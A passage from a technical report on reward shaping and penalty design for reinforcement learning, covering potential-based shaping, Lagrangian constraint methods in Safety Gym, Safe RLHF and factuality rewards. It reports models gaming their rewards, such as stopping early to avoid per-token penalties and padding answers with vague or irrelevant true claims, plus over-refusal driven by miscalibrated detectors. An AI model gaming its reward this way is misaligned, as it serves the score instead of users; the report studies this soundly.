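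The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever a rollout stops. Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the shaping reward for the last move, but the sum then ends one state sooner, with γ^(N−1) Φ(s_(N−1)), which also depends on the route. In the row of positions, a goal potential of zero makes the final move worth 100 − 9 = 91 and brings the direct route back to 97. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the rule also covers rollouts that the software cuts off after a fixed number of steps. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately keeps non-zero potentials in final states, giving up the guarantee for a stronger effect on learning speed.

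### A count with a refund

For a language model, the state is the prompt and the text so far. The number of unwanted outputs written so far is therefore a function of the state, and it can serve as a potential. (Where the state does not record the past, as with a robot's position, *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the guarantee to potentials that depend on the history of states.)

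Let Φ be −λ times the number of unwanted outputs so far, with γ = 1. When the count rises from c to c + 1, the extra reward is −λ(c + 1) + λc = −λ. When it stays the same, the extra reward is zero. The potential must return to zero at the end, so an answer with N unwanted outputs then receives an extra reward of λN, which fully cancels the penalties applied as those outputs occurred.

The table tracks a five-sentence answer whose second and fourth sentences are unwanted. Both λ and the pass-or-fail penalty are 1, and the table omits the task reward.

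| Reward | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | End | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count penalty | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Count potential | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Pass-or-fail penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Pass-or-fail penalty with count potential | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |

An ordinary count penalty is never given back, so it changes the task. Suppose each "galactic" adds 0.3 to a story's task reward and λ is 0.5. The best story under the count penalty never uses the word, whereas the best story under the count potential uses it as often as it would without shaping. A designer who chooses the count penalty therefore needs a reason other than faster learning to think that each "galactic" does half a point of damage, so that ten do five points.

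Potential-based shaping also preserves any flaw in the task reward. If stories full of "galactic" scored highest with Baldo and colleagues' preference reward model, they would still score highest after the designer added a count potential. To fix such a flaw, the designer needs to change the objective.

In work on language models, "reward shaping" often refers to added rewards that are not subtracted again when the model undoes its progress. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, defines shaping as steering a model "without substantially altering the optimal policy" and lists response length among its common targets. A plain length penalty does not guarantee that the optimal policy will stay largely the same. The survey also warns that each added shaping term gives the model something new to exploit.

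The last row of the table applies when the designer's real objective is pass-or-fail, for instance because a single false claim makes a report unusable. The total is the same as under the pass-or-fail penalty alone, so the best policy is also the same, but the feedback now arrives at the second and fourth sentences. In principle, this keeps the pass-or-fail objective while providing the guidance of a graded penalty.

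This shaping doesn't help standard GRPO, which uses only the total reward of a rollout. The charges and the refund cancel in every rollout, so the advantages don't change, and the model would still learn nothing about the unwanted sentences from a group with no clean answer. Crediting each token only with the rewards that come after it doesn't help either, because from any point on, the shaping rewards sum to λ times the count already reached, whatever the continuation.

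Many reinforcement learning methods keep a *Q-value* for each action in each state, which estimates the total future reward after taking that action. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as a learner without shaping whose Q-values start higher by Φ(s). According to Bahrpeyma, the result covers learners that store a separate value for each state and action, and the two learners behave identically only if they choose actions based on differences between Q-values.

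A count potential is thus equivalent to an initial guess that a text with three unwanted outputs is worth 3λ less than a clean one. GRPO stores no value estimates, so it cannot use such a guess. A method that trains a value network can, but only while the network is still inaccurate. Shaping lowers the true value of a state and of every action in it by the same Φ(s), so the true advantages do not change.

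Discounting gives the penalty an effect again, but not a safe one. If training discounts rewards by 0.9 per token while the potential uses γ = 1, a refund that arrives 50 tokens after an unwanted output is discounted to 0.5% of its size at that token. The refund then offsets almost none of the charge, which acts much like an ordinary count penalty. Using 0.9 in the potential as well makes the theorem hold again, but unwanted outputs can then receive positive shaping rewards. With λ = 1 and ten unwanted outputs already in the text, a harmless token receives −9 + 10 = 1 and an eleventh unwanted output receives −9.9 + 10 = 0.1. The unwanted output is still the worse choice, by 0.9. Müller and Kudenko describe how, in general, a small fall in potential produces a positive shaping reward when potentials are negative and γ is below 1.

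### A charge for every step

The simplest count penalty treats every step as an unwanted output. Robotics and planning researchers call this the *action-penalty representation*, in which the learner receives a penalty for each action until it reaches the goal. In the *goal-reward representation*, the learner receives a reward only at the goal. In a simple maze, both make the shortest route the best one, provided the goal-reward version includes some discounting. But they can differ enormously in how long the learner takes to first find the goal.

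Suppose a learner in a corridor must move forward 20 times in a row to reach a goal, and any wrong move returns it to the start. If only the goal gives a reward and all Q-values start at zero, they stay equal until the learner first reaches the goal. Choosing between the two moves at random, it needs about 2.1 million moves on average, and each extra position doubles that number. With a penalty of 1 per move, an action's Q-value falls when the learner tries it. The untried action then looks better, so the learner explores systematically without any special exploration method.

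Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, analysed this effect for Q-learning, a standard method that updates Q-values after each action. Earlier work had concluded that a learner without prior knowledge could need a number of actions that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, unless the designer extended the algorithm. Koenig and Simmons proved that a penalty for each action is enough to make this worst-case number polynomial. Raising the initial Q-values also works, which is consistent with Wiewiora's later result.

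The proof concerns the worst-case time to reach a goal in tasks where each action always has the same effect in a given state and the learner starts with no knowledge of its environment. A language model, however, can already write plausible answers when reinforcement learning begins, and GRPO keeps no Q-values that a penalty could lower. If all the answers in a group have the same length, a per-token penalty cancels out of their advantages. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect a per-token penalty to improve a language model's exploration.

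A per-step penalty also changes the task whenever a rollout can end in more than one way. Müller and Kudenko show that adding a constant c to every reward is equivalent to using the constant potential Φ = c/(γ − 1), except at the last step. For c = −1 and γ = 0.9, Φ is 10. Each ordinary step then carries a penalty of 1, and the last step must carry a penalty of 10, the discounted total for continuing forever. Without that final penalty, a learner can reduce its total penalty by ending the rollout early. Müller and Kudenko note that an earlier paper on constant reward shifts omitted this condition.

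*The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2002) compares the two representations for robots near traps such as staircases and steep slopes, where reaching the goal matters more than reaching it quickly. Suppose a safe route takes 20 steps, while a shortcut takes two but has a 50% chance of leaving the robot stuck forever. With a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.9, the robot takes the shortcut, because it is worth 0.45 and the safe route is worth only 0.9¹⁹, or about 0.14. With a penalty of 1 per step and no discounting, the safe route's total penalty is 20, but the shortcut's expected penalty is infinite because a stuck robot is penalized forever, so the robot takes the safe route.

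Discounting the penalties reverses this choice again. At γ = 0.9, the total penalty is about 8.8 for the safe route and about 6.0 for the shortcut. If falling into the trap ended the rollout instead of leaving the robot stuck, the shortcut would have the lower total even without discounting, at 2 against 20. A language model can end its answer at any token, so if each token is penalized, it can always avoid further penalties by stopping early.

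### Potentials that mislead or change

The theorem holds for every potential, even one that rewards moving away from the goal. A bad potential slows training but doesn't change which policy is best. The natural choice in Klassen's slides is to set Φ(s) to the highest total reward obtainable from s. An optimal action then earns a shaped reward of zero and any other action earns less on average, so the learner only has to look one step ahead.

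Müller and Kudenko found that even this ideal potential can fail to help. They tested it in a 25-by-25 grid where the learner had to travel from one corner to the opposite one. With initial Q-values of zero, the learner improved quickly, although its performance took many more steps to stabilise. With initial Q-values of 1 or −1, it had not converged after 100,000 training steps. If the initial values are too high, each action looks worse once tried, so the learner has to try them all. If they are too low, the first action tried looks good even when it is a poor one.

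To fix this, they add a constant to the potential in all non-final states, which aligns the shaping rewards with the initial Q-values. In theory the constant doesn't change the best policy, but in their experiments it improved learning, including with neural networks. It works less well when rollouts are short or when the learner must distinguish good endings from bad ones, because the potential of a final state has to stay at zero. A designer who adds a count potential can therefore expect the best policy to stay the same, but has to test whether training gets faster.

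The potential may also change during training. Bahrpeyma reviews a 2012 theorem by Devlin and Kudenko that allows this if the shaping reward uses one state's potential at the time the learner leaves it and the next state's potential at the time the learner arrives. The arrival term of one step then still cancels the departure term of the next. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving a potential throughout training, using a model that interprets images.

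Software that stores old rollouts and recalculates their rewards can break the pairing. Suppose the designer raises λ from 0.5 to 1, and the software updates only the arrival terms. A harmless step in a text with three unwanted outputs should get a shaping reward of zero, but it now gets −3 + 1.5 = −1.5. Recalculating both terms with the new λ avoids this error, although the learner's rewards still change slightly each time λ changes.

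Learned additions to the reward are now appearing in language model training too. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents a method that learns a shaping function from a range of tasks and adds it to a reward model's score. When training uses only the total score of a response, a strictly potential-based function that ends at zero changes nothing, because it adds the same amount to every response to a prompt. Any function that does affect the ranking of responses therefore also changes the objective.

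Other researchers have tried to make arbitrary bonuses safe. One common bonus rewards a learner for visiting unfamiliar states, and it can permanently distract the learner from the task. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) puts such bonuses into potential-based form. As Bahrpeyma explains, it sets the final potential so that the last step takes back the whole accumulated bonus, the reverse of the refund for a count. A later method by the same group can take the bonus back at any point before the end. Taking back the whole bonus can also remove its benefit. Bahrpeyma reports that on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game that demands long exploration, training with these corrections did no better than training without a bonus. The method in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) kept the benefit there. It uses the learner's own value estimates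 to adjust the bonus only as much as needed to stop a worse action from overtaking a better one.

The same paper describes the failure of a conversion that was supposed to be safe. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues published a way to turn any reward that depends on the current state and action into a changing potential. Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the conversion can change which policy is best, and proposed a simpler method that adds the advice openly and reduces its weight to zero during training. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) is an early version of that work.

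In GRPO, fading out a count penalty suits the method better than refunding it, because a fading penalty changes the total rewards while it lasts. A designer could start with a pass-or-fail penalty plus a count penalty, then gradually lower the weight of the count penalty to zero. The switch from graded to pass-or-fail scoring in *RL Grokking Recipe* is an abrupt version of this schedule. The objective becomes purely pass-or-fail only when the weight reaches zero. The model then needs enough further training, with enough clean answers in its groups, to unlearn anything it did only to reduce the count.

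## Robots charged for each contact with a hazard

A count penalty without a refund changes the task, and λ determines by how much. Researchers who train robots often set a limit on the average number of unwanted outputs and let an automatic rule adjust λ during training until the robot meets the limit.

### The Safety Gym tasks

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) is a set of simulated environments for testing such methods. A robot on a cluttered floor must reach a series of goals, press a series of buttons or push a box to a series of targets. The simplest robot, Point, can only turn and drive forwards or backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs. The hazards include forbidden areas, fragile vases, fixed pillars, moving objects and wrong buttons. Each of the nine combinations of robot and task has one version with some hazards and another with many, making 18 environments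 in total.

The robot receives a reward for the task and, separately, a cost of 1 for each step in which it does something unsafe. An episode's total cost is therefore its number of unsafe steps. Touching two hazards in the same step adds 1, the same as touching one, but staying in a forbidden area for 40 steps adds 40. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei used episodes of 1,000 steps and limited the average total cost to 25.

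The comparison covered five algorithms. PPO and TRPO, standard methods that limit how far each update can change the policy, ignored the cost. The Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO adjust the penalty weight λ automatically. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) calculates a new penalty weight from scratch at every update. The table gives averages over all 18 tasks, scaled so that PPO scores 1 in every column.

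| Algorithm | Task reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost per step during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods almost eliminated the excess cost but earned only a quarter to a third of PPO's reward. The loss of reward varied by robot. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 0.57 with Point and 0.05 with Doggo, which could learn to walk but not to walk safely. CPO earned more because it exceeded the cost limit on nearly every task. Ray and colleagues tuned the algorithms by hand and warn that better settings may exist.

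Later benchmarks widened the range of hazards. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) includes tasks with speed limits. In *CRAX* (2026), some costs grow as the robot moves deeper into a hazard, so even a single step can receive a graded penalty.

### Why a fixed weight is hard to choose

A designer may know how many contacts are acceptable, but Ray and colleagues point out that no formula converts this number into λ before training. If λ is too small, the robot learns unsafe behaviour, and if λ is too large, it may learn nothing. The right value also depends on the scale of the reward. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) note in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that multiplying every reward by 10 also multiplies the ideal λ by 10, although the best policy stays the same.

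Sometimes no fixed penalty per contact, λ, produces the desired number of contacts. Suppose a robot can take a fast route with a reward of 10 and 60 contacts, a middle route with a reward of 6 and 25 contacts, or a careful route with a reward of 4 and no contacts. With this penalty, the fast route has the highest total when λ is below 0.1, and the careful route does when λ is above 0.1. At exactly 0.1, both total 4 and the middle route totals 3.5. Raising λ therefore changes the number of contacts from 60 to 0, because the middle route never has the highest total.

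*Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties, reports a similar problem in an experiment with a target of 70%. The penalty weights tried spanned six orders of magnitude, but none reached the target. Of those that satisfied the constraint, the one closest to the target gave 74% accuracy, while automatic adjustment reached the target with 84% accuracy.

### Adjusting the weight during training

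The *Lagrangian method* turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight. It looks for the policy π and the weight λ that solve

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

where J_R is the average task reward, J_C is the average count and d is the limit. If the count exceeds the limit, the expression falls as λ rises, so the minimisation pushes λ up. If the count is below the limit, the minimisation pushes λ towards zero. In practice, the software repeats four steps:

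1. Run a batch of episodes with the current policy.
2. Calculate the average count J_C.
3. Replace λ with max(0, λ + K_I (J_C − d)), where K_I sets the speed of adjustment.
4. Update the policy with the task reward minus λ times the cost.

Suppose the limit is 25 contacts, K_I is 0.01 and λ starts at zero. If the first batch averages 85 contacts, 60 over the limit, λ rises by 0.01 × 60, from 0 to 0.6. If the second averages 45, λ rises from 0.6 to 0.8. If the third averages 15, 10 below the limit, λ falls from 0.8 to 0.7.

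The method's main weakness is that λ, as a running total of past excesses, lags behind the robot's behavior. In this example, the robot is already more careful than it needs to be after the third batch, yet λ is higher than after the first batch, when the count was 60 over the limit. The robot keeps getting more cautious until λ has fallen far enough, and then the count rises again before λ has risen enough to stop it. Stooke and colleagues saw such oscillations, or an initial overshoot that took a long time to settle, in most Safety Gym tasks.

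Their remedy comes from control engineering, where a running total of errors is only one part of a common type of controller. A *PID controller* (for proportional, integral and derivative) sets

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Here Δ is the current excess over the limit, and I is the running total of Δ and cannot fall below zero. ∂ is the increase in the count since the previous batch, or zero if the count fell. The next table applies the formula to the same three counts, with K_P = K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.

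| Batch | Average count | Excess | λ, running total only | λ, with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85 | 60 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 45 | 20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 15 | −10 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

With the proportional term, λ is highest when the excess is largest and falls as soon as the count does. The derivative term can raise λ before the robot exceeds the limit. If the count rose from 15 to 24 in the fourth batch, a K_D of 0.01 would add 0.09 to λ.

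In the four Safety Gym tasks that Stooke and colleagues studied most closely, the proportional term reduced the total excess during training across a wide range of K_I values. Raising K_I alone could also remove the oscillations, but λ then swung between extremes and the robot earned less reward. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID and ordinary Lagrangian training on its own tasks, even after considerable tuning, so the improvement may not carry over to every task.

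A fixed weight can also enforce a limit exactly if the penalty applies only to the excess. Suppose the robot in the earlier example chooses at random between the fast and careful routes at the start of each episode. Choosing the fast route more often raises the average reward by 0.1 for each contact it adds to the average count. With a penalty of λ · max(0, J_C − 25), the best average is exactly 25 contacts for any λ above 0.1. Optimization theorists call this an *exact penalty* because a finite weight gives the exact solution. If the excess is squared, the best average becomes 25 + 0.05/λ, which is 30 at λ = 0.01, 25.5 at λ = 0.1 and above the limit at any finite weight. An exact penalty is difficult to set because the designer rarely knows the threshold, here 0.1. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses an exact penalty for language models. Its theoretical bound requires a λ of at least the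 largest possible reward divided by a small tolerance, but in practice the method uses a moderate fixed value.

### The average count and the chance of any violation

The robot that mixes the two routes meets the limit of 25 contacts per episode on average, but about 42% of its episodes have 60 contacts and the rest have none.

A limit on the average doesn't control how violations are spread over episodes. Suppose policy A commits one violation in every episode, while policy B commits a hundred in one episode out of a hundred and none in the rest. Both average one violation per episode, so a count penalty of λ per violation subtracts λ from each policy's average return. The probability of any violation in an episode is 100% for A and 1% for B, so a pass-or-fail penalty of λ subtracts an average of λ from A's return and 0.01λ from B's. If a single violation ruins an episode, B is far better.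 If the damage grows faster than the number of violations, as when a motor survives brief overloads but burns out in a long one, A may be better.

*Markov's inequality* gives the strongest general conclusion that the average supports. For a count N that is never negative and any positive number a,

P(N ≥ a) ≤ E[N] / a

Limiting the average number of unsafe steps per episode also limits how often an episode can have many of them. If N is the number of unsafe steps in an episode, episodes with at least a unsafe steps contribute at least a · P(N ≥ a) to the average, so P(N ≥ a) is at most the average divided by a. With a = 1, the probability of any unsafe step is at most the average count. To guarantee a probability of at most 1% in this way, the designer would have to limit the average to 0.01. Safety Gym's limit of 25 guarantees only that at most a quarter of episodes have 100 or more unsafe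 steps. A robot that averages exactly 25 over 1,000-step episodes could have at least one unsafe step in anywhere from 2.5% to 100% of them.

Measurements in *Saute RL* show that a policy with a low average cost can still have some episodes with high costs. In a task with a simulated car, TRPO-Lagrangian had an average cost of 16.7 during training, but the worst tenth of episodes had costs of 51 or more. The PID version had a lower average, 13.7, but its worst hundredth of episodes had costs of 83 or more, compared with 64 for TRPO-Lagrangian. The paper's proposed method, which lets the robot observe how much of its cost allowance remains, reduced the average to 0.22 with only a slightly lower task score. At least 99% of its episodes had no cost, so the rest must have averaged at least 22, which makes this policy similar to policy B.

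To limit the probability of any violation, a designer can replace the count with a pass-or-fail cost, which is 1 for an episode with a violation and 0 otherwise. The average of that cost is the share of episodes with a violation, and the Lagrangian method works as before. But as with any pass-or-fail penalty, the learning signal is weak while nearly every episode contains a violation. Ray and colleagues mention another option from earlier work, limiting the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst 1%. With the count as the cost, that average is 1 for policy A and 100 for policy B.

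The distinction disappears if the limit is zero, because a count that averages zero is zero in practically every episode. *SB-TRPO* (2025) tests existing algorithms with this limit on Safety-Gymnasium and reports the probability of a safe episode alongside the reward. However, λ can never fall under the ordinary update rule when the limit is zero.

The timing of violations within an episode can matter too. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) proposes measuring the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in an episode. On this measure, 25 separate one-step contacts score 1 and a single contact lasting 25 steps scores 25.

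### Safe answers that offset unsafe ones

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied the Lagrangian method to a language model. They asked people to judge helpfulness and harmfulness separately, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harmfulness judgments. The cost model gives harmful responses a score above zero and harmless ones a score below zero. Ideally, every response would score zero or less, but standard reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce this, so the researchers limited the average cost.

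They compared the method with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better but improved them less than automatic adjustment did, as judged by the language model GPT-4. After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on their test prompts had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%, according to human labels. Each round also used new human judgments, and the later ones added prompts that had drawn harmful responses from earlier versions of the model, so automatic adjustment accounts for only part of this fall.

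Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, object that the average lets very safe responses make up for unsafe ones. If one response has a cost of −10 and another a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, and the model meets the limit even though the second response is unsafe. The problem is worse for these responses than for robots in Safety Gym, because a robot's count of contacts cannot be negative. An episode without contacts can therefore offset at most 25 contacts in other episodes, whereas a response's cost can fall even below −10.

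Their method, RePO, replaces the cost C with max(C, 0). The two responses then have costs of 0 and 5, and the average of 2.5 correctly shows a violation. Making a safe response safer doesn't change its penalty, so training optimizes only its helpfulness. For unsafe responses, training also applies a penalty of λ times the cost. The update for λ adds a multiple of the average of max(C, 0), up to a maximum, so λ never falls.

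The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF. The cost model and GPT-4 judged responses to different, partly overlapping sets of prompts.

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe, cost model | Safe, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Supervised only | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
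| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

In the Safe RLHF rows, responses with low costs offset unsafe ones. With Alpaca-7B, the average cost was far below zero, but the same cost model still rated more than 9% of responses unsafe. RePO produced more safe responses without reducing average helpfulness. However, it did not make every response safe, which was its stated goal, and GPT-4 rated far fewer responses safe than the cost model used in training did.

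*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) raises a separate objection, that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet even the average limit. The paper proposes a constraint that holds with high confidence.

### Limits inside GRPO

GRPO can prevent the Lagrangian method from working, because dividing by a group's standard deviation can cancel λ. In *Safety as a Budget*, Han (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images, with limits of 10% each on harmful help and refusals of harmless requests. On harmful prompts, the task reward and the penalty both depended on the same detector score, so λ cancelled out. Over three runs, λ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, but the model still gave harmful answers to 10.2% of new adversarial prompts, compared with 8.9% after training without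 limits.

One remedy is to normalise the task reward and each cost separately, as GDPO does. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, using a 3-billion-parameter model that plans routes for a simulated car. They used pass-or-fail costs and set limits of 1% on the share of plans that caused a collision, left the drivable area or went in the wrong direction. The model's overall benchmark score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.774 with separate normalisation and 0.743 when they combined the rewards and costs before normalising.

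Training directly on the overall score gave 0.612, below the starting model's 0.651. The overall score drops to zero after any violation, however good the rest of the plan is, so it often gives no useful signal. The constrained model still exceeded its limits, as 4.3% of its plans led to collisions and 7.2% left the drivable area. It also made less progress along the route. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses the same separate normalisation for robots that act on images and instructions.

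Another problem Han identifies is that the Lagrangian method enforces the limit on the detector's average, not on the true rate. The detector reported an average refusal probability of 18% when the true rate was 2%. To bring the detector's average down to 10%, the model would have needed a refusal rate of −6%. The weight on refusals therefore kept rising, which pushed the model to answer requests it should have refused. A detector that reads too low has the opposite effect. When Han distorted another detector's scores in this way, the harm weight fell to zero, and the model gave harmful help on 12.2% of adversarial prompts, compared with 7.5% with the undistorted scores.

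Han corrected the detector using a few hundred labelled responses from training. With separate normalisation, harmful answers fell to 4.8% on average over three runs, compared with 7.6% without the correction. The model refused 4% of harmless test requests. When a system prompt told the untrained model to decline harmful requests, its harm rate was similar, at 5.0%, but it refused 25% of the harmless requests.

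The limit applies only to the training prompts, which Han chose for their difficulty. On the test prompts, even ordinary training produced a harm rate below 10%, so the test results do not show whether the method can hold a model to a chosen rate on new prompts.

Han also tested whether a designer could copy the harm weight λ from a successful run and keep it fixed. In the run with automatic adjustment, λ peaked at 2 and settled at 1.42, and the harm rate was 7.6%. Fixing λ at 1.42 in a new run gave a harm rate of 12.0%, about the same as with no limit, while fixing it at 2 gave 8.1%. With a different detector, fixing λ at 2 gave 9.7%, compared with 7.1% for automatic adjustment with corrected scores.

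## False statements: fining the share or fining any error

Long answers from language models often mix true and false statements, and researchers have tried both penalty designs to reduce the false ones. One design rewards the share of claims that are true. If six of ten claims are true, the reward is 0.6, which equals 1 minus a rate penalty of 0.4 for the other four. The other design, a pass-or-fail penalty, gives a reward of 1 to an answer without errors and 0 to any other answer. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained the same models with each design and found that the pass-or-fail reward removed more false claims and did less harm to the answers.

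### Splitting an answer into claims

To score the share of true claims, a detector first has to find the claims. Much of this work uses VeriScore, which Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) introduced in *VERISCORE* as a way to evaluate finished models. It works in three steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into short claims.
2. A search engine looks for evidence on each claim.
3. A language model decides whether the evidence supports the claim.

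The earlier tools FActScore and SAFE were designed to check every claim in an answer. VeriScore checks only claims that someone could look up, which excludes opinions and advice. *VeriFastScore* (2025), which presents a faster version of VeriScore, defines a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with the details of time and place needed to identify it.

The sentence "Bellevue is a public hospital in New York with 1,600 beds" contains three claims. If the search results confirm that the hospital is public and in New York but do not mention the number of beds, VeriScore counts two of the three claims as supported. It treats a claim without evidence the same as a claim that the evidence contradicts.

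### Adding detail and relevance to the share

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, turned this measurement into a reward for reinforcement learning. The original software took about two minutes per answer, so they ran its steps in parallel and reduced the time to under five seconds. For an answer in the required format, their reward is

r = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · R_rel

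where T is the number of claims and F is the number with support. Here λ is the weight on detail, unlike in the rest of this report's formulas, and μ is the weight on relevance. The 1 in the first denominator avoids division by zero. It also makes one correct claim worth only 0.5, while 50 correct claims out of 50 are worth 0.98.

The second term is meant to keep the model from raising its share just by writing less, since one correct fact is much easier to write than 50 facts without an error. The logarithm makes each further supported claim worth less than the one before.

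The third term, R_rel, is meant to discourage answers that are detailed and accurate but mostly irrelevant. In an early experiment, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by calling him an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. R_rel is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise.

The table shows each term's average effect on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct across six sets of questions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o rated the trained model's answer more helpful than the untrained model's.

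| Terms in the reward | Supported share | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Share only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Share and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Share and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

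The detail term made the answers longer but less helpful, because the model added correct general statements that had little to do with the question. The relevance term reversed the loss in helpfulness. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose the version with λ = 0, which has no explicit reward for detail, as their main model.

The last row also shows how extra length weakens a rate penalty. The model in that row has almost the same supported share as the main model, but its answers contain 17.0 unsupported claims instead of 10.8.

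### Rewarding only answers without a contradiction

Chen, Asai and colleagues call their pass-or-fail reward *binary retrieval-augmented reward*, or Binary RAR. Before training, they collected up to ten web pages for each prompt. During training, a search selects the eight passages most relevant to the model's answer, and a 32-billion-parameter language model compares the whole answer with them. The reward is 0 if it finds a contradiction and 1 otherwise. Omissions and claims that the passages do not mention do not lower the reward.

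They trained two Qwen3 models using GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt. The table gives false claims as a percentage of all claims in long answers, and wrong answers as a percentage of short questions where the model could also reply "I don't know". In AlpacaEval, a judge model compares answers to everyday requests, with an adjustment for length. The last column averages ten tests of general ability.

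| Model | Reward | False claims | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Untrained | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Pass-or-fail | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Untrained | 66.2% | 68.7% | 41.7 | 58.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | VeriScore | 46.9% | 62.2% | 38.4 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Pass-or-fail | 37.7% | 41.9% | 43.0 | 58.2 |

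With the larger model, the two rewards differed by only three points on false claims but by almost twelve on AlpacaEval. The model trained with the pass-or-fail reward cut its biographies from 30.0 claims to 13.6, almost entirely by removing false claims, since the number of correct ones fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped the VeriScore run after 1,000 steps to limit the damage to other abilities, while the other runs typically lasted 2,000. More training might have closed the small gap in false claims, but the AlpacaEval score had already fallen by 23%. The choice of final test does not explain the result, because the test counted a claim as false if the evidence did not support it, which is closer to VeriScore's criterion than to the pass-or-fail reward's.

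### Vague and irrelevant truths

The model trained with VeriScore raised its reward in unhelpful ways, by adding correct information that had little to do with the question and by replacing specific details with general statements that were almost certain to be true.

Suppose an answer contains ten claims. The evidence supports six, does not mention three and contradicts one. The table shows how four rewards change when that answer changes. Chen, Asai and colleagues tested all four, and the two in the middle columns were variations on VeriScore.

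| Change to the answer | Supported share | 1 if that share is at least 0.5 | Share not contradicted | 1 if nothing is contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 1 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Remove the contradicted claim | 0.67 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Remove the three unmentioned claims | 0.86 | 1 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Add ten true but irrelevant claims | 0.80 | 1 | 0.95 | 0 |

The supported share rises most when the three unmentioned claims are removed, even if all three are true, and least when the actual error is removed. The unmentioned claims are often the specific details that a search is least likely to confirm. Under the pass-or-fail reward, only removing the error helps.

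Vagueness is sometimes the right response to uncertainty. In one example from Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, the untrained model wrote that Bellevue's emergency department was among the country's busiest and invented a number of annual visits. The trained model called it one of the busiest in New York City and gave no number. Readers are no worse off without an invented figure, but they would be if the model had known the correct one and left it out.

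### Whether grading made the difference

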